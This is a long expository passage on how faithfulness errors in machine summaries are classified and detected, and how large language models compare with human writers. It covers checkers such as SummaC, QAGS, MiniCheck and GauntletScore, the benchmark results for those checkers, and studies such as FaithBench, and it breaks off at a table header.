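FRANK reports nearly equal figures for the pointer-generator and BertSumExtAbs, 26.5% and 27.2%, because it counts meaningless sentences and unexplained pronouns together with false statements. Someone deciding whether to trust a summary needs these errors counted separately, because a reader can at least see that something is wrong with a malformed sentence.

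### Applying the types to newer models

FRANK's types still describe many errors by recent models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* includes a summary in which a GPT model wrongly names Claude as the model closest to human writers on one measure. The source document names GPT, so this would be an entity error in FRANK.

In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied a related scheme on a larger scale. Crowd workers checked summaries of news, medical papers, meetings and other documents, produced by eight systems including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and BART. The scheme has four types: out-of-article errors, entity errors, relation errors, and sentences that contradict the source so badly that they need major revision. It has no separate type for errors between sentences. The mix of types did not differ significantly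 between proprietary and open-source language models, or between English and Chinese.

Krippendorff's alpha for faithfulness was 0.58, but for each sentence the workers saw one AI-written argument that it was faithful, another that it was not, and a tentative verdict. Shared advice can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. In an older dataset, workers had seen a single AI verdict. When two experts rechecked a sample of it, 95% of the wrong labels matched the AI's suggestion. Showing both sides seems to have reduced this problem. Balanced accuracy against the experts' labels (the average of the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful sentences) was 93%, compared with 80% for the older dataset.

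Language models also struggle to identify errors in how sentences relate to each other. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) used language models to plant errors of FRANK's types, except grammar, in machine-written summaries, then asked other models to name each error's type. GPT-5 correctly named 64% of the predicate errors, 42% of the coreference errors and 17% of the link errors. The test included only 30 link errors, and models got no credit for noticing an error but choosing the wrong type. People also disagree about types, so some of these failures may reflect unclear boundaries between the categories.

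*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) proposes describing each error in plain words instead of assigning it to a category. If a summary wrongly says that the police ordered Amazon to cease operations, a description can specify whether the company, the authority or the order itself is wrong. But this requires deciding whether two differently worded descriptions refer to the same error, which the researchers do with a language model.

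## Testing automatic checkers against human labels

People can't compare every machine summary with its source, so researchers have built automatic checkers that estimate whether a summary is faithful to its source. They test these checkers against the human labels from annotation studies.

The kinds of checker are easiest to compare on one example. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) quotes an article about the world's oldest person, who had died a few weeks after her 117th birthday. The article's next sentence says that she was born on March 5, 1898. Bottom-Up summarised this as "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898", giving her date of birth as her date of death.

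### Scoring pairs of sentences

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. Most of its training examples are pairs of single sentences, so it can fail when the first text is a whole article. *SummaC* gives an example of a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is not supported by the document. When the model was given both texts whole, it estimated a 0.91 probability that the document entailed the summary.

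The SummaC checker therefore splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler of SummaC's two versions takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages them, which gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67. The 0.04 correctly marks the unsupported sentence, but the average partly hides it, and any cut-off below 0.67 would let the summary through. The conjunctive rule would use the lowest score instead, which would catch more errors, but one mistaken low score would be enough to reject a faithful summary. SummaC's second version learns from examples how to weigh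 all the scores for each sentence, not just the highest.

The checker scores the sentence with the false date of death against each of two sentences in the article. The first reports the death without a date, and the second gives the date as her date of birth, so both scores should be low. They may not be, because entailment models sometimes rely on shared words, and the false sentence shares nearly all of its words with the article. Durmus and colleagues found a model that gave a score of 73% to a claim that inspectors had rated a hospital ward in Wrexham "inadequate", when the source sentence said only that staff at the hospital had been under considerable pressure.

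Splitting the article can also cause false alarms. "The world's oldest person, who was born in 1898, has died" is faithful, but it combines the article's two sentences, and neither entails it alone. When *SummaC* compared summary sentences with two document sentences at a time, the results hardly changed.

### Asking questions about the summary

FEQA, Durmus and colleagues' checker, picks out names and noun phrases in the summary and uses a language model to write a question that each phrase answers. For "March 5, 1898", the question might be "When did the world's oldest person die?" Another model then looks for the answer in the article. The article gives no date of death, so the model should mark the question unanswerable, which counts as a mismatch. FEQA scores each question by the words that the two answers share, and averages the scores.

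*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes a similar checker called QAGS. It usually asks 20 questions and has the same model answer them from the summary and from the article. For one rugby report, QAGS asked who had scored his first try of the season. The model answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and, correctly, "Joel Moon" from the article. Mismatches like this show readers where the summary is wrong.

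The method can fail at each step. In the example about the oldest person, the answering model might return "March 5, 1898" because it is the only date in the article. The checker might also generate the question "Who died on March 5, 1898?" That question presupposes the error, and the answer "the world's oldest person" would match, as happened with the question about the coal mine in the study by Maynez and colleagues. With one mismatch and one match, the sentence would score 0.5.

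Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's questions by hand and found that the answering model behaved correctly on 78. Scoring answers by counting shared words caused further errors. For example, a correct answer gets at most half the credit if the summary says "Donald Trump" and the article says "the President of the United States Donald Trump". Question-answering checkers are also slow, processing 20 to 40 documents a minute in *SummaC*'s speed test, compared with more than 400 for SummaC.

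### Why rewritten summaries are harder to check

Durmus and colleagues also tested how well checkers work on heavily rewritten summaries. They left out any summary sentence copied from the article as a full sentence or one continuous passage, and had crowd workers judge the rest. The table gives the correlations between the checkers' scores and the human judgements in their study and in the one by Wang and colleagues.

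| Study | Automatic score | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durmus and colleagues | Words shared with the article (ROUGE-1) | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| | BERTScore | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Entailment | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| | FEQA | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Wang and colleagues | BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| | QAGS | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Word overlap was weakly correlated with faithfulness on CNN/Daily Mail and uncorrelated with it on XSum, where the summaries reuse few of the article's phrases. FEQA's correlation was only 0.06 lower on XSum than on CNN/Daily Mail, and the XSum figure has a margin of error of about 0.11 because the sample had only 286 sentences. Durmus and colleagues' claim that every score did significantly worse on XSum is therefore too strong.

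The drop for QAGS is much clearer. Details missing from the XSum articles can't explain it, because Wang and colleagues put each article's opening sentence back before the test. But the human labels were also less reliable on XSum, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34, compared with 0.51 on CNN/Daily Mail. People also seem to find rewritten summaries harder to judge.

### Small trained checkers

Some researchers train one model to decide whether a document supports a claim, instead of chaining several models together. People have labelled too few real errors to train such a model, so developers make artificial ones. FactCC, an early example, learned from summaries that simple rules had altered, for instance by negating a sentence. In *SummaC*'s tests, where guessing would score 50%, FactCC scored 76% on labels its own developers collected, but no more than 63% on five other sets.

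*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) uses language models to produce harder training examples. GPT-3.5 breaks a claim into separate facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. If the fact is that a woman died at 117, the sentences could be "She was born in March 1898" and "She died in April 2015". GPT-4 then writes one document that includes all the sentences and others that each leave one out. The first document supports the claim but the others usually don't, so the checker has to learn to verify every detail.

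The second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, the program deletes the document's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

This training targets claims that are mostly right. In one broadcast, a guest agreed that airlines can't control the weather but insisted that they can control labour problems. The summary said that airlines blame both and that "experts disagree". That sentence makes four claims, and only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is unsupported.

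Both methods create unfaithful examples by removing evidence. The false date of death is a different kind of error, because the date appears in the article but refers to something else. MiniCheck probably has to learn to detect such errors from the entailment dataset. It also returns only a probability, so a user can't see which part of a sentence is wrong. Splitting each sentence into facts and checking each one separately would help locate the error, but it lowered the best MiniCheck model's average score from 74.7% to 73.3%.

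### LLM judges

An LLM can act as a judge without special training, given only instructions. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) includes a typical prompt, written for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt defines hallucination as "information that is not supported by the article" and instructs the model to give a reason and the exact words of the first hallucination, or "none" if there isn't one. A good judge would return "March 5, 1898" for the example and explain that this is the woman's date of birth.

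Results can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT with four prompts from other papers. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries by the newest systems in the study, it scored between 48% and 66%, where guessing would again score 50%. With the prompt for step-by-step reasoning, it scored 50%. A judge may also rely on facts from its training data. If the summary gave the woman's real date of death, the judge might accept it even though the article doesn't mention it.

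Large models also cost more to run. *MiniCheck* reports that checking about 13,000 claims in 2024 cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with its own best model.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

Most of the percentages above are *balanced accuracy*, which is

Balanced accuracy = (share of faithful summaries accepted + share of unfaithful summaries caught) ÷ 2.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compares a checker that combines the answers of three AI models with one of those models, "Reader A", used alone. One of its test sets has 558 CNN/Daily Mail summaries, 501 faithful and 57 unfaithful. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published rates.

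| | Always answering "faithful" | Reader A | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries accepted (of 501) | 501 | 488 | 476 |
| Unfaithful summaries caught (of 57) | 0 | 21 | 33 |
| Plain accuracy | 89.8% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 67.1% | 76.5% |
| Unfaithful share of accepted summaries | 10.2% | 6.9% | 4.8% |

A program that labels every summary faithful is right 89.8% of the time but detects none of the unfaithful ones. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish the two real checkers, which each labelled 509 summaries correctly. GauntletScore caught 12 more unfaithful summaries than the other checker and wrongly rejected 12 more faithful ones. Balanced accuracy gives each unfaithful summary almost nine times as much weight as each faithful one, because there are almost nine times as many faithful summaries.

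That weighting suits someone who mainly wants to find errors, but it doesn't account for how often a warning is right. GauntletScore flagged 58 summaries, 25 of which were faithful. The last row of the table may matter most to readers, because it shows that filtering with this checker would cut the share of unfaithful summaries they see from about one in ten to one in twenty.

Balanced accuracy also makes datasets easier to compare. In the six sets that *SummaC* combined, the share of summaries labelled faithful ranged from about 7% to 91%. A program that called every summary faithful would have a plain accuracy equal to that share, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% on every set.

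### Pooling the labels

Developers often tested new checkers on labels they had collected themselves, and the checkers tended to do well. FEQA had the highest correlations in its developers' study, but came seventh out of eight when *SummaC* tested it on six datasets.

*TRUE* (2022) pooled 11 datasets covering summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking. It measures the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen faithful text higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so it needs no cut-off. Two entailment checkers (one of them SummaC) and a question-answering checker averaged 81% to 82% on nine of the datasets, and no other method exceeded 72.2%. Averaging the three checkers' scores for each text raised the result to 86.0%. The checkers often made different mistakes, so two could offset an error by the third.

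All three checkers did worse when the source was longer than about 200 words, as most news articles are. They also missed small errors in otherwise accurate text. In one article, police had interviewed the French politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she had been paid for fake work. The summary said the claims were about her working illegally. The question-answering checker gave this summary a high score because most of its questions had the same answer in both texts.

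Tang and colleagues suspected that pooled results flattered checkers in another way. Many of the labelled summaries came from old systems, whose errors are often obvious. They combined nine sets of labels for CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, including those from SummEval, PolyTope, FRANK and the study by Maynez and colleagues, into a benchmark called AggreFact. They then divided the summaries into three groups by the type of system that wrote them:

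- **Old:** systems from before the Transformer, such as the pointer-generator and Bottom-Up.
- **Early Transformer:** systems such as BertSumExtAbs and GPT-2.
- **Newest:** BART, PEGASUS and T5, which were the strongest summarisers of their kind at the time.

The old systems produced 73% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, so an overall score would mostly reflect how well a checker handled their errors. The table gives balanced accuracy for each group. The XSum averages leave out Goyal and Durrett's detector because it was trained on the labels of the older XSum summaries.

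| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail: old | Early Transformer | Newest | XSum: old | Early Transformer | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval (questions) | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| QAFactEval (questions) | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC, trained version | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| ChatGPT, yes/no answer | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
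| Average of nine checkers (eight on XSum) | 72.6 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 60.1 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, all nine checkers did worse on the newest systems' summaries than on the old ones, and their average score fell by almost 13 points. QAFactEval beat the earlier QuestEval by 15 points on old summaries but was two points behind it on the newest. Much of the apparent progress had therefore been in catching errors that summarisers no longer made. Scores did not fall in this way on XSum, but checkers were already doing badly there.

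The results for individual checkers are less certain, because the newest systems made few errors on CNN/Daily Mail, leaving only about 57 unfaithful summaries in that part of the test. The results also depend on how the cut-off is chosen. When Tang and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each of the original datasets, SummaC's trained version did best on the newest CNN/Daily Mail summaries, with 70.3%. With a single cut-off for all the datasets, its score fell to 61.0% and QuestEval's rose from 63.7% to 70.2%.

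They also measured how many errors of each type the checkers caught, but these figures can be misleading. ChatGPT caught about 82% of the XSum summaries that contained a single type of error, but its balanced accuracy on XSum implies that it also rejected roughly half of the faithful summaries.

### The best results so far

*MiniCheck* introduced a successor benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which keeps only the newest group of summaries from AggreFact. It adds language-model summaries of interviews and meetings, and several sets of claims from other tasks, such as question answering. The public leaderboard now averages balanced accuracy over 11 datasets, only four of which consist of summaries.

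Scores have risen since 2024. The best MiniCheck model averaged 74.7% on the original ten datasets, and GPT-4 averaged 75.3%. A larger, 7-billion-parameter version later led the leaderboard at 77.4%, according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*. By November 2026, the top five checkers were all *decision models*, which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. The table compares the leading checkers with earlier ones on the four summary datasets.

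| Checker | Tested | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Interviews | Meetings | Average of the four | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simpler version | 2024 | 51.1 | 61.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| MiniCheck (best 2024 model) | 2024 | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 73.8 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| Clef | 2026 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 81.1 | 74.9 | 79.0 |
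| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 82.4 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 76.6 | 79.5 |

The last column overstates how quickly checkers improved on summaries, partly because the leaderboard later added a dataset on which the newer checkers do well. On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max would average about 78.4%, nearly four points above MiniCheck. On the four summary datasets, it is less than two points ahead. Its largest gain over MiniCheck was in checking Wikipedia claims against the sources they cite, where it scored 87.1% and MiniCheck scored 72.2%.

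GauntletScore's average of 79.51% is slightly higher than any on the leaderboard, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so it is effectively tied with nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it. They finalised the checker before the test and ran it once, which guards against tuning it to the answers. However, the labels are public, so any model on the leaderboard may have been trained on them.

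Hobbs and Hinson's checker did much better on CNN/Daily Mail than the others on the leaderboard, the next best of which scored 70.1%. It checks each part of a claim with more than one model and counts evidence against the claim only if two models agree. They credit part of the gain to checking summaries one sentence at a time, which helps to isolate a single wrong detail. However, with only 57 unfaithful summaries, the confidence interval for the checker's score runs from 69.8% to 83.0%.

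Combining the three models may not be necessary. One of them, a general-purpose language model called "Reader C", scored 79.6% alone on a sample of 2,992 claims, compared with 80.0% for the whole system, and the difference was not significant. Checkers with similar scores can still suit different uses. On the same sample, Reader A accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 68% of the unsupported ones, while Reader C classified about 80% of both correctly. An editor with little time for false alarms might therefore prefer Reader A, while one who reviews every warning might prefer Reader C.

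Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) report higher figures in *FaithLens*, but on a different scale. Their checker has 8 billion parameters and explains its decisions. During training, it was rewarded if its explanation helped a weaker model reach the right answer. It averaged 86.4% and GPT-5.2 86.1%, a difference too small to rank them. Running FaithLens on 1,200 samples cost about 10 cents, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

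These averages can't be compared with the leaderboard. Si and colleagues used a version of LLM-AggreFact from which other researchers had removed doubtful labels, and added another dataset. They also used macro-F1, which reflects what share of a checker's warnings are correct. On the 558 CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Reader A's answers would score 70.7% on macro-F1 instead of 67.1%. In the FaithLens tests, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 80.7%, three points above its leaderboard result.

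Even the best checkers make many mistakes on summaries. GauntletScore caught 58% of the unfaithful summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and 85% of those from XSum, but it also rejected 35% of the faithful XSum summaries. The CNN/Daily Mail and XSum summaries in the LLM-AggreFact benchmark all come from BART and similar systems. If newer language models make subtler errors, checkers could do worse on their summaries than on the benchmark, as they did when summarisers improved before.

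## Large language models compared with hired writers

Most of the news summaries in these checker tests come from systems trained on hundreds of thousands of articles and their reference summaries. By 2022, large language models could summarise an article from an instruction alone. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) compared ten such models with older summarisers, then the best one with freelance writers. They hired writers because the reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail and XSum are too poor to show how well people can summarise.

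When raters chose the summaries they preferred, they liked the model's as much as the writers'. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* lists this result among the evidence behind claims that language models have solved summarisation, but people can prefer a summary that isn't faithful.

### Ratings of the models

Zhang and colleagues asked ten models to summarise 100 articles from each dataset, in three sentences for CNN/Daily Mail and one for XSum. They gave every model five example articles with reference summaries, and also tested six OpenAI models with the instruction alone. For comparison, they included PEGASUS and BRIO, two systems *fine-tuned* (trained further) on the datasets.

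Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary, using guidelines based on SummEval's. They scored coherence and relevance from 1 to 5 and faithfulness as yes or no. The table shows some of the systems. Sizes are in parameters, the numbers that a network learns.

| Summaries | CNN/Daily Mail: faithful | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
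| *Instruction only* | | | | | | |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 | 80% | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Instruct Ada (350 million) | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 | 81% | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| Instruct Curie (6.7 billion) | 97% | 4.24 | 4.59 | 96% | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Instruct Davinci (175 billion) | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| *With five examples* | | | | | | |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 99% | 3.95 | 4.34 | 69% | 4.69 | 4.03 |
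| Instruct Ada (350 million) | 84% | 3.84 | 4.07 | 63% | 3.54 | 3.07 |
| Instruct Davinci (175 billion) | 98% | 4.13 | 4.49 | 77% | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| *Fine-tuned* | | | | | | |
| PEGASUS | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BRIO | 94% | 3.94 | 4.40 | 58% | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| *Reference summaries* | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the differences in faithfulness between the better systems are too small to rank them. On XSum, Instruct Davinci was far more faithful than the fine-tuned systems when prompted with the instruction alone.

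### Why instruction tuning mattered more than size

Instruct Ada, Curie and Davinci are versions of GPT-3 with *instruction tuning*, which is further training on many tasks written as instructions. Given only the instruction, Instruct Ada beat the original GPT-3 on every measure, although the original is 500 times larger.

GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, and it often did not follow the instruction to summarise. Given an article about a £140,000 Hermès handbag, it wrote that the bag was the most expensive in the world, which contradicts the article. It then added the question "What is the main idea of the article?" Instruct Davinci summarised the same article correctly.

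Much of the benefit of instruction tuning therefore seems to come from getting the model to do the task at all. Examples can have a similar effect. On CNN/Daily Mail, five examples raised GPT-3's faithfulness from 76% to 99%, well above the 84% that Instruct Ada reached with the same examples. So size did matter once both models were doing the task. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that instruction tuning, not size, is the key holds only for models given no examples.

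The evidence also comes almost entirely from OpenAI's models. The one other instruction-tuned model, from Anthropic, was tested only with examples in its prompt. Its summaries were faithful 94% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail and 70% on XSum, no better than those of large models without instruction tuning.

### How bad examples made a good model less faithful

Adding five XSum examples to the prompt reduced Instruct Davinci's faithfulness from 97% to 77%, with the same articles and no change to the model's parameters. Five CNN/Daily Mail examples made almost no difference (99% and 98%).

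Here, a model that rarely hallucinated began to do so after it was given a handful of XSum's references, which is good evidence that the references encourage hallucination. Goyal and Durrett had tested this explanation earlier, but their test relied on a detector that made mistakes.

The examples also raised Instruct Davinci's coherence score from 4.41 to 4.83 and its relevance score slightly. A reader judging by general impression might well have preferred the less faithful summaries.

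### The comparison with freelance writers

Zhang and colleagues hired six writers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, after a trial in which candidates summarised five articles. Three writers summarised each of 100 articles, half from each dataset, in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. The researchers paid them $4 per article and estimated that each summary would take 12 to 15 minutes to write.

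The researchers wanted to compare summaries of the same length, but Instruct Davinci kept exceeding its word limit, so they asked it for 25 words. Its summaries averaged 52 words and the writers' averaged 53.

Six raters, including one of the writers, then compared the same 100 pairs without knowing who or what had written each summary, and could call a pair equal. Overall, they preferred the model's summaries as often as the writers'. When they judged which summary contained more facts, they chose the more heavily rewritten one 51.1% of the time.

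Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.32 for the question about facts but 0.07 for overall preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each rater had a consistent taste of their own. Their example is the rater who had also been a writer and preferred the model 57% of the time, despite writing in a very different style. But with 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 57% could easily be due to chance.

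Raters who were guessing would also produce an even split with an alpha near 0. The result shows that these raters could not agree on which summary was better, but it does not show that the summaries were equally good. Experts also struggled to agree in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), where average agreement was 0.044 when they compared summaries from several systems with GPT-3.5's. According to the paper, stricter rules might raise agreement only artificially, by hiding real differences in what people like.

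The writers paraphrased much more than the model. About 81% of the words in their summaries also appeared in the article, compared with 92% for Instruct Davinci. Density, the measure of copying used in SummEval, was 2.1 words for the writers and 12.1 for the model. The researchers examined ten pairs by hand and found that both the writers and the model often combined sentences, but only the model copied whole ones. This copying probably raised the model's faithfulness ratings.

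### What GPT-3 did to evaluation against references

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had already found that people preferred an instruction-tuned GPT-3 to older systems. They collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. For each article, three crowd workers chose the best and worst of three summaries, one each from GPT-3, BRIO and T0. T0 had been trained on many tasks, including CNN/Daily Mail and XSum.

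The table gives the share of articles on which a majority of workers chose each system, along with the ROUGE-L scores. Those scores come from older articles in the standard test sets, which had reference summaries.

| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: best | BBC: worst | XSum: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
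| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |

GPT-3 was the clear favourite and had the lowest ROUGE scores. On XSum it was 20 points behind BRIO.

BRIO and T0 were trained to imitate the reference summaries, but GPT-3, as far as is known, was not. T0 scored higher than GPT-3 on the three datasets it was trained on (CNN, Daily Mail and XSum), but slightly lower on Newsroom, which was not in its training data. On XSum, a system can also score higher by adding details that are missing from the article but happen to match the reference, which puts faithful summaries at a disadvantage.

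The problem lies more in the references than in the way ROUGE counts words. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers rate how closely CNN/Daily Mail summaries matched the references. GPT-3 came last of four systems, with 2.74 out of 5, and BRIO came first with 3.07. When workers instead judged how well the summaries covered the article's important points, GPT-3 came first with 3.76, and the references scored 2.94.

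Better reference summaries can make ROUGE a better measure of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of −0.27 between systems' ROUGE-L scores and faithfulness ratings on XSum, so the less faithful systems tended to have higher ROUGE-L scores. The correlation became positive when they used the freelance writers' summaries as references. But hiring writers for every new set of articles is expensive.

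Goyal and colleagues concluded that automatic faithfulness checkers fail on GPT-3's summaries too. On CNN articles, four of the five checkers they tested scored GPT-3 below BRIO, although the researchers rarely found errors in GPT-3's summaries. However, they treated the raters' preferences as the correct ranking. BRIO copied more of its text from the CNN articles, so its summaries could have been more faithful than GPT-3's even though raters liked them less. On XSum, where the raters often complained of BRIO's errors, four of the five checkers did rank GPT-3 first.

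### Whether people check the summaries they prefer

Goyal and colleagues asked raters to choose the summaries they would like to see while browsing the web. They also told raters to check the facts carefully and mark down any summary with factual errors. Some raters evidently noticed errors, since misleading or incorrect information was the main reason they gave for calling BRIO the worst on BBC articles. They may have spotted some errors just by seeing that the three summaries disagreed.

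Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by having workers from the same pool rate summaries without seeing the article, so they could not check the summaries against it. Across 12 fine-tuned systems, these workers' average scores correlated at 0.93 with those from workers who saw the article. GPT-3's summaries scored 3.72 from workers without the article and 3.76 from workers with it. Both sets of scores rose strongly with summary length.

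A case study of four workers is consistent with this. When they had the article, their scores for a summary correlated at 0.40 with their own scores without it, but at only 0.19 with the scores of other workers who also had it. These results give little sign that reading the article changed the workers' judgements, although they were judging coverage rather than faithfulness, and a summary that looks good may well be good.

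In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how much errors affect overall ratings. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group marked the errors in them. Refusing to do the task lowered the overall rating most, much more than being false or unfaithful to the request.

Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the errors that crowd workers found with those the researchers found. The workers missed more factual and faithfulness errors when the text was assertive. The study doesn't give separate figures for news summaries, but the same problem probably affects them because they usually sound confident.

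### What the faithfulness ratings show on their own

The yes/no ratings are better evidence of faithfulness than the preferences. They suggest that few of Instruct Davinci's short news summaries were unfaithful, 1% on CNN/Daily Mail and 3% on XSum. Each rate is based on only 100 summaries, so the true rates could be several points higher.

The workers also seem to have been lenient. They accepted 37% of the XSum references, whereas trained annotators in the study by Maynez and colleagues found only 23% faithful, even though rejecting a reference in that study required a unanimous vote. The samples differed, but the gap is too large to be mostly chance. If the workers caught about 63 of every 77 unfaithful references, and missed errors in Instruct Davinci's summaries at the same rate, the model's rate of unfaithful summaries on XSum would rise from 3% to about 4%. The correction would be larger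 if a fluent model's errors are harder to spot than a journalist's extra details.

These ratings also do not cover the summaries that matched the writers'. Zhang and colleagues report that 98% of Instruct Davinci's summaries were faithful, compared with 93% of a sample of the writers'. But the 98% is an average from the first experiment, in which the model had different instructions. In the second experiment, raters compared its new 50-word summaries with the writers' only for overall preference and number of facts, so a summary with an invented fact could win on both.

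### Later comparisons with people

The models in these studies are long obsolete, and later comparisons have produced conflicting results. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks, with 50 new documents for each. Raters preferred the models' summaries to the human references on every task. For news, however, the references were CNN/Daily Mail-style website highlights, not newly commissioned summaries.

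Pu and colleagues had annotators count hallucinations separately. For single news articles, the annotators found 8 in GPT-4's 50 summaries and 13 in the references. GPT-4's rate is much higher than the one Zhang and colleagues' workers found for an older and weaker model, which is another reason to think those workers missed errors. The result also shows that raters can prefer a model whose summaries still contain a fair number of hallucinations.

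In 2026, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reached the opposite conclusion about preference. Crowd workers ranked human summaries above those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The human summaries scored higher on faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence.

For the study, paid writers also produced 120 new summaries without AI. DiverseSumm, the study's only news dataset, groups several articles about the same event. On 24 of these groups, the new human summaries beat the models' average faithfulness score by 0.38 points out of 5, compared with 0.32 for the original references. The difference between these margins is too small to mean much with 24 samples, but the result does not support the idea that the models lost only because the original references were unusually good.

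People did better here than in the study by Zhang and colleagues, possibly because they had up to two hours per summary and most of their sources were longer and harder than a news article. On research papers, LLM judges rated human summaries as more faithful than LLM summaries, by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 for the longest. Language models may therefore compare best with people on short news articles.

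## Where recent language models still misreport the source

The five models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* scored below people on faithfulness, but an average score doesn't show what was wrong with their summaries. For *FaithBench*, which covers an earlier generation of models, annotators marked individual hallucinations in 750 summaries by ten models in use in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found a clear and unwelcome hallucination in 57% of the summaries. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so this is not an estimate of how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

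### How the researchers chose difficult cases

Researchers at Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, led the study. They took the summaries from the company's hallucination leaderboard, a public ranking of language models that used about 1,000 passages at the time. Over 60% of these came from PolyTope, SummEval, FRANK and the study by Maynez and colleagues, and the rest from fact-checking datasets. Some passages contain unrelated facts placed side by side to trick a model into connecting them.

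The team ran five automatic detectors on the summaries and called a summary "challenging" if the detectors disagreed about it. They kept 115 passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging. Removing passages with stray text or too much sports terminology left 75, about half of them between 106 and 380 words long.

This selection saved the annotators from labelling errors that software can already find. But detectors usually agree when a summary is plainly faithful, so it also removed most of the good summaries. If a model hallucinated in 40% of its summaries of the 115 difficult passages and in none of its summaries of the other roughly 885, its overall rate would be about 5%. The true rate is unknown because nobody labelled the summaries of the other passages, but it could easily be this far below the published one.

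### Unwanted, benign and questionable hallucinations

Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, labelled the summaries, and two or three read each one. The models had rewritten so much that searching a passage for matching words often failed, so the annotation software highlighted the sentences closest in meaning to the text the annotator selected. Annotators gave each hallucinated or suspect span one of three labels.

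| Label | Meaning | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
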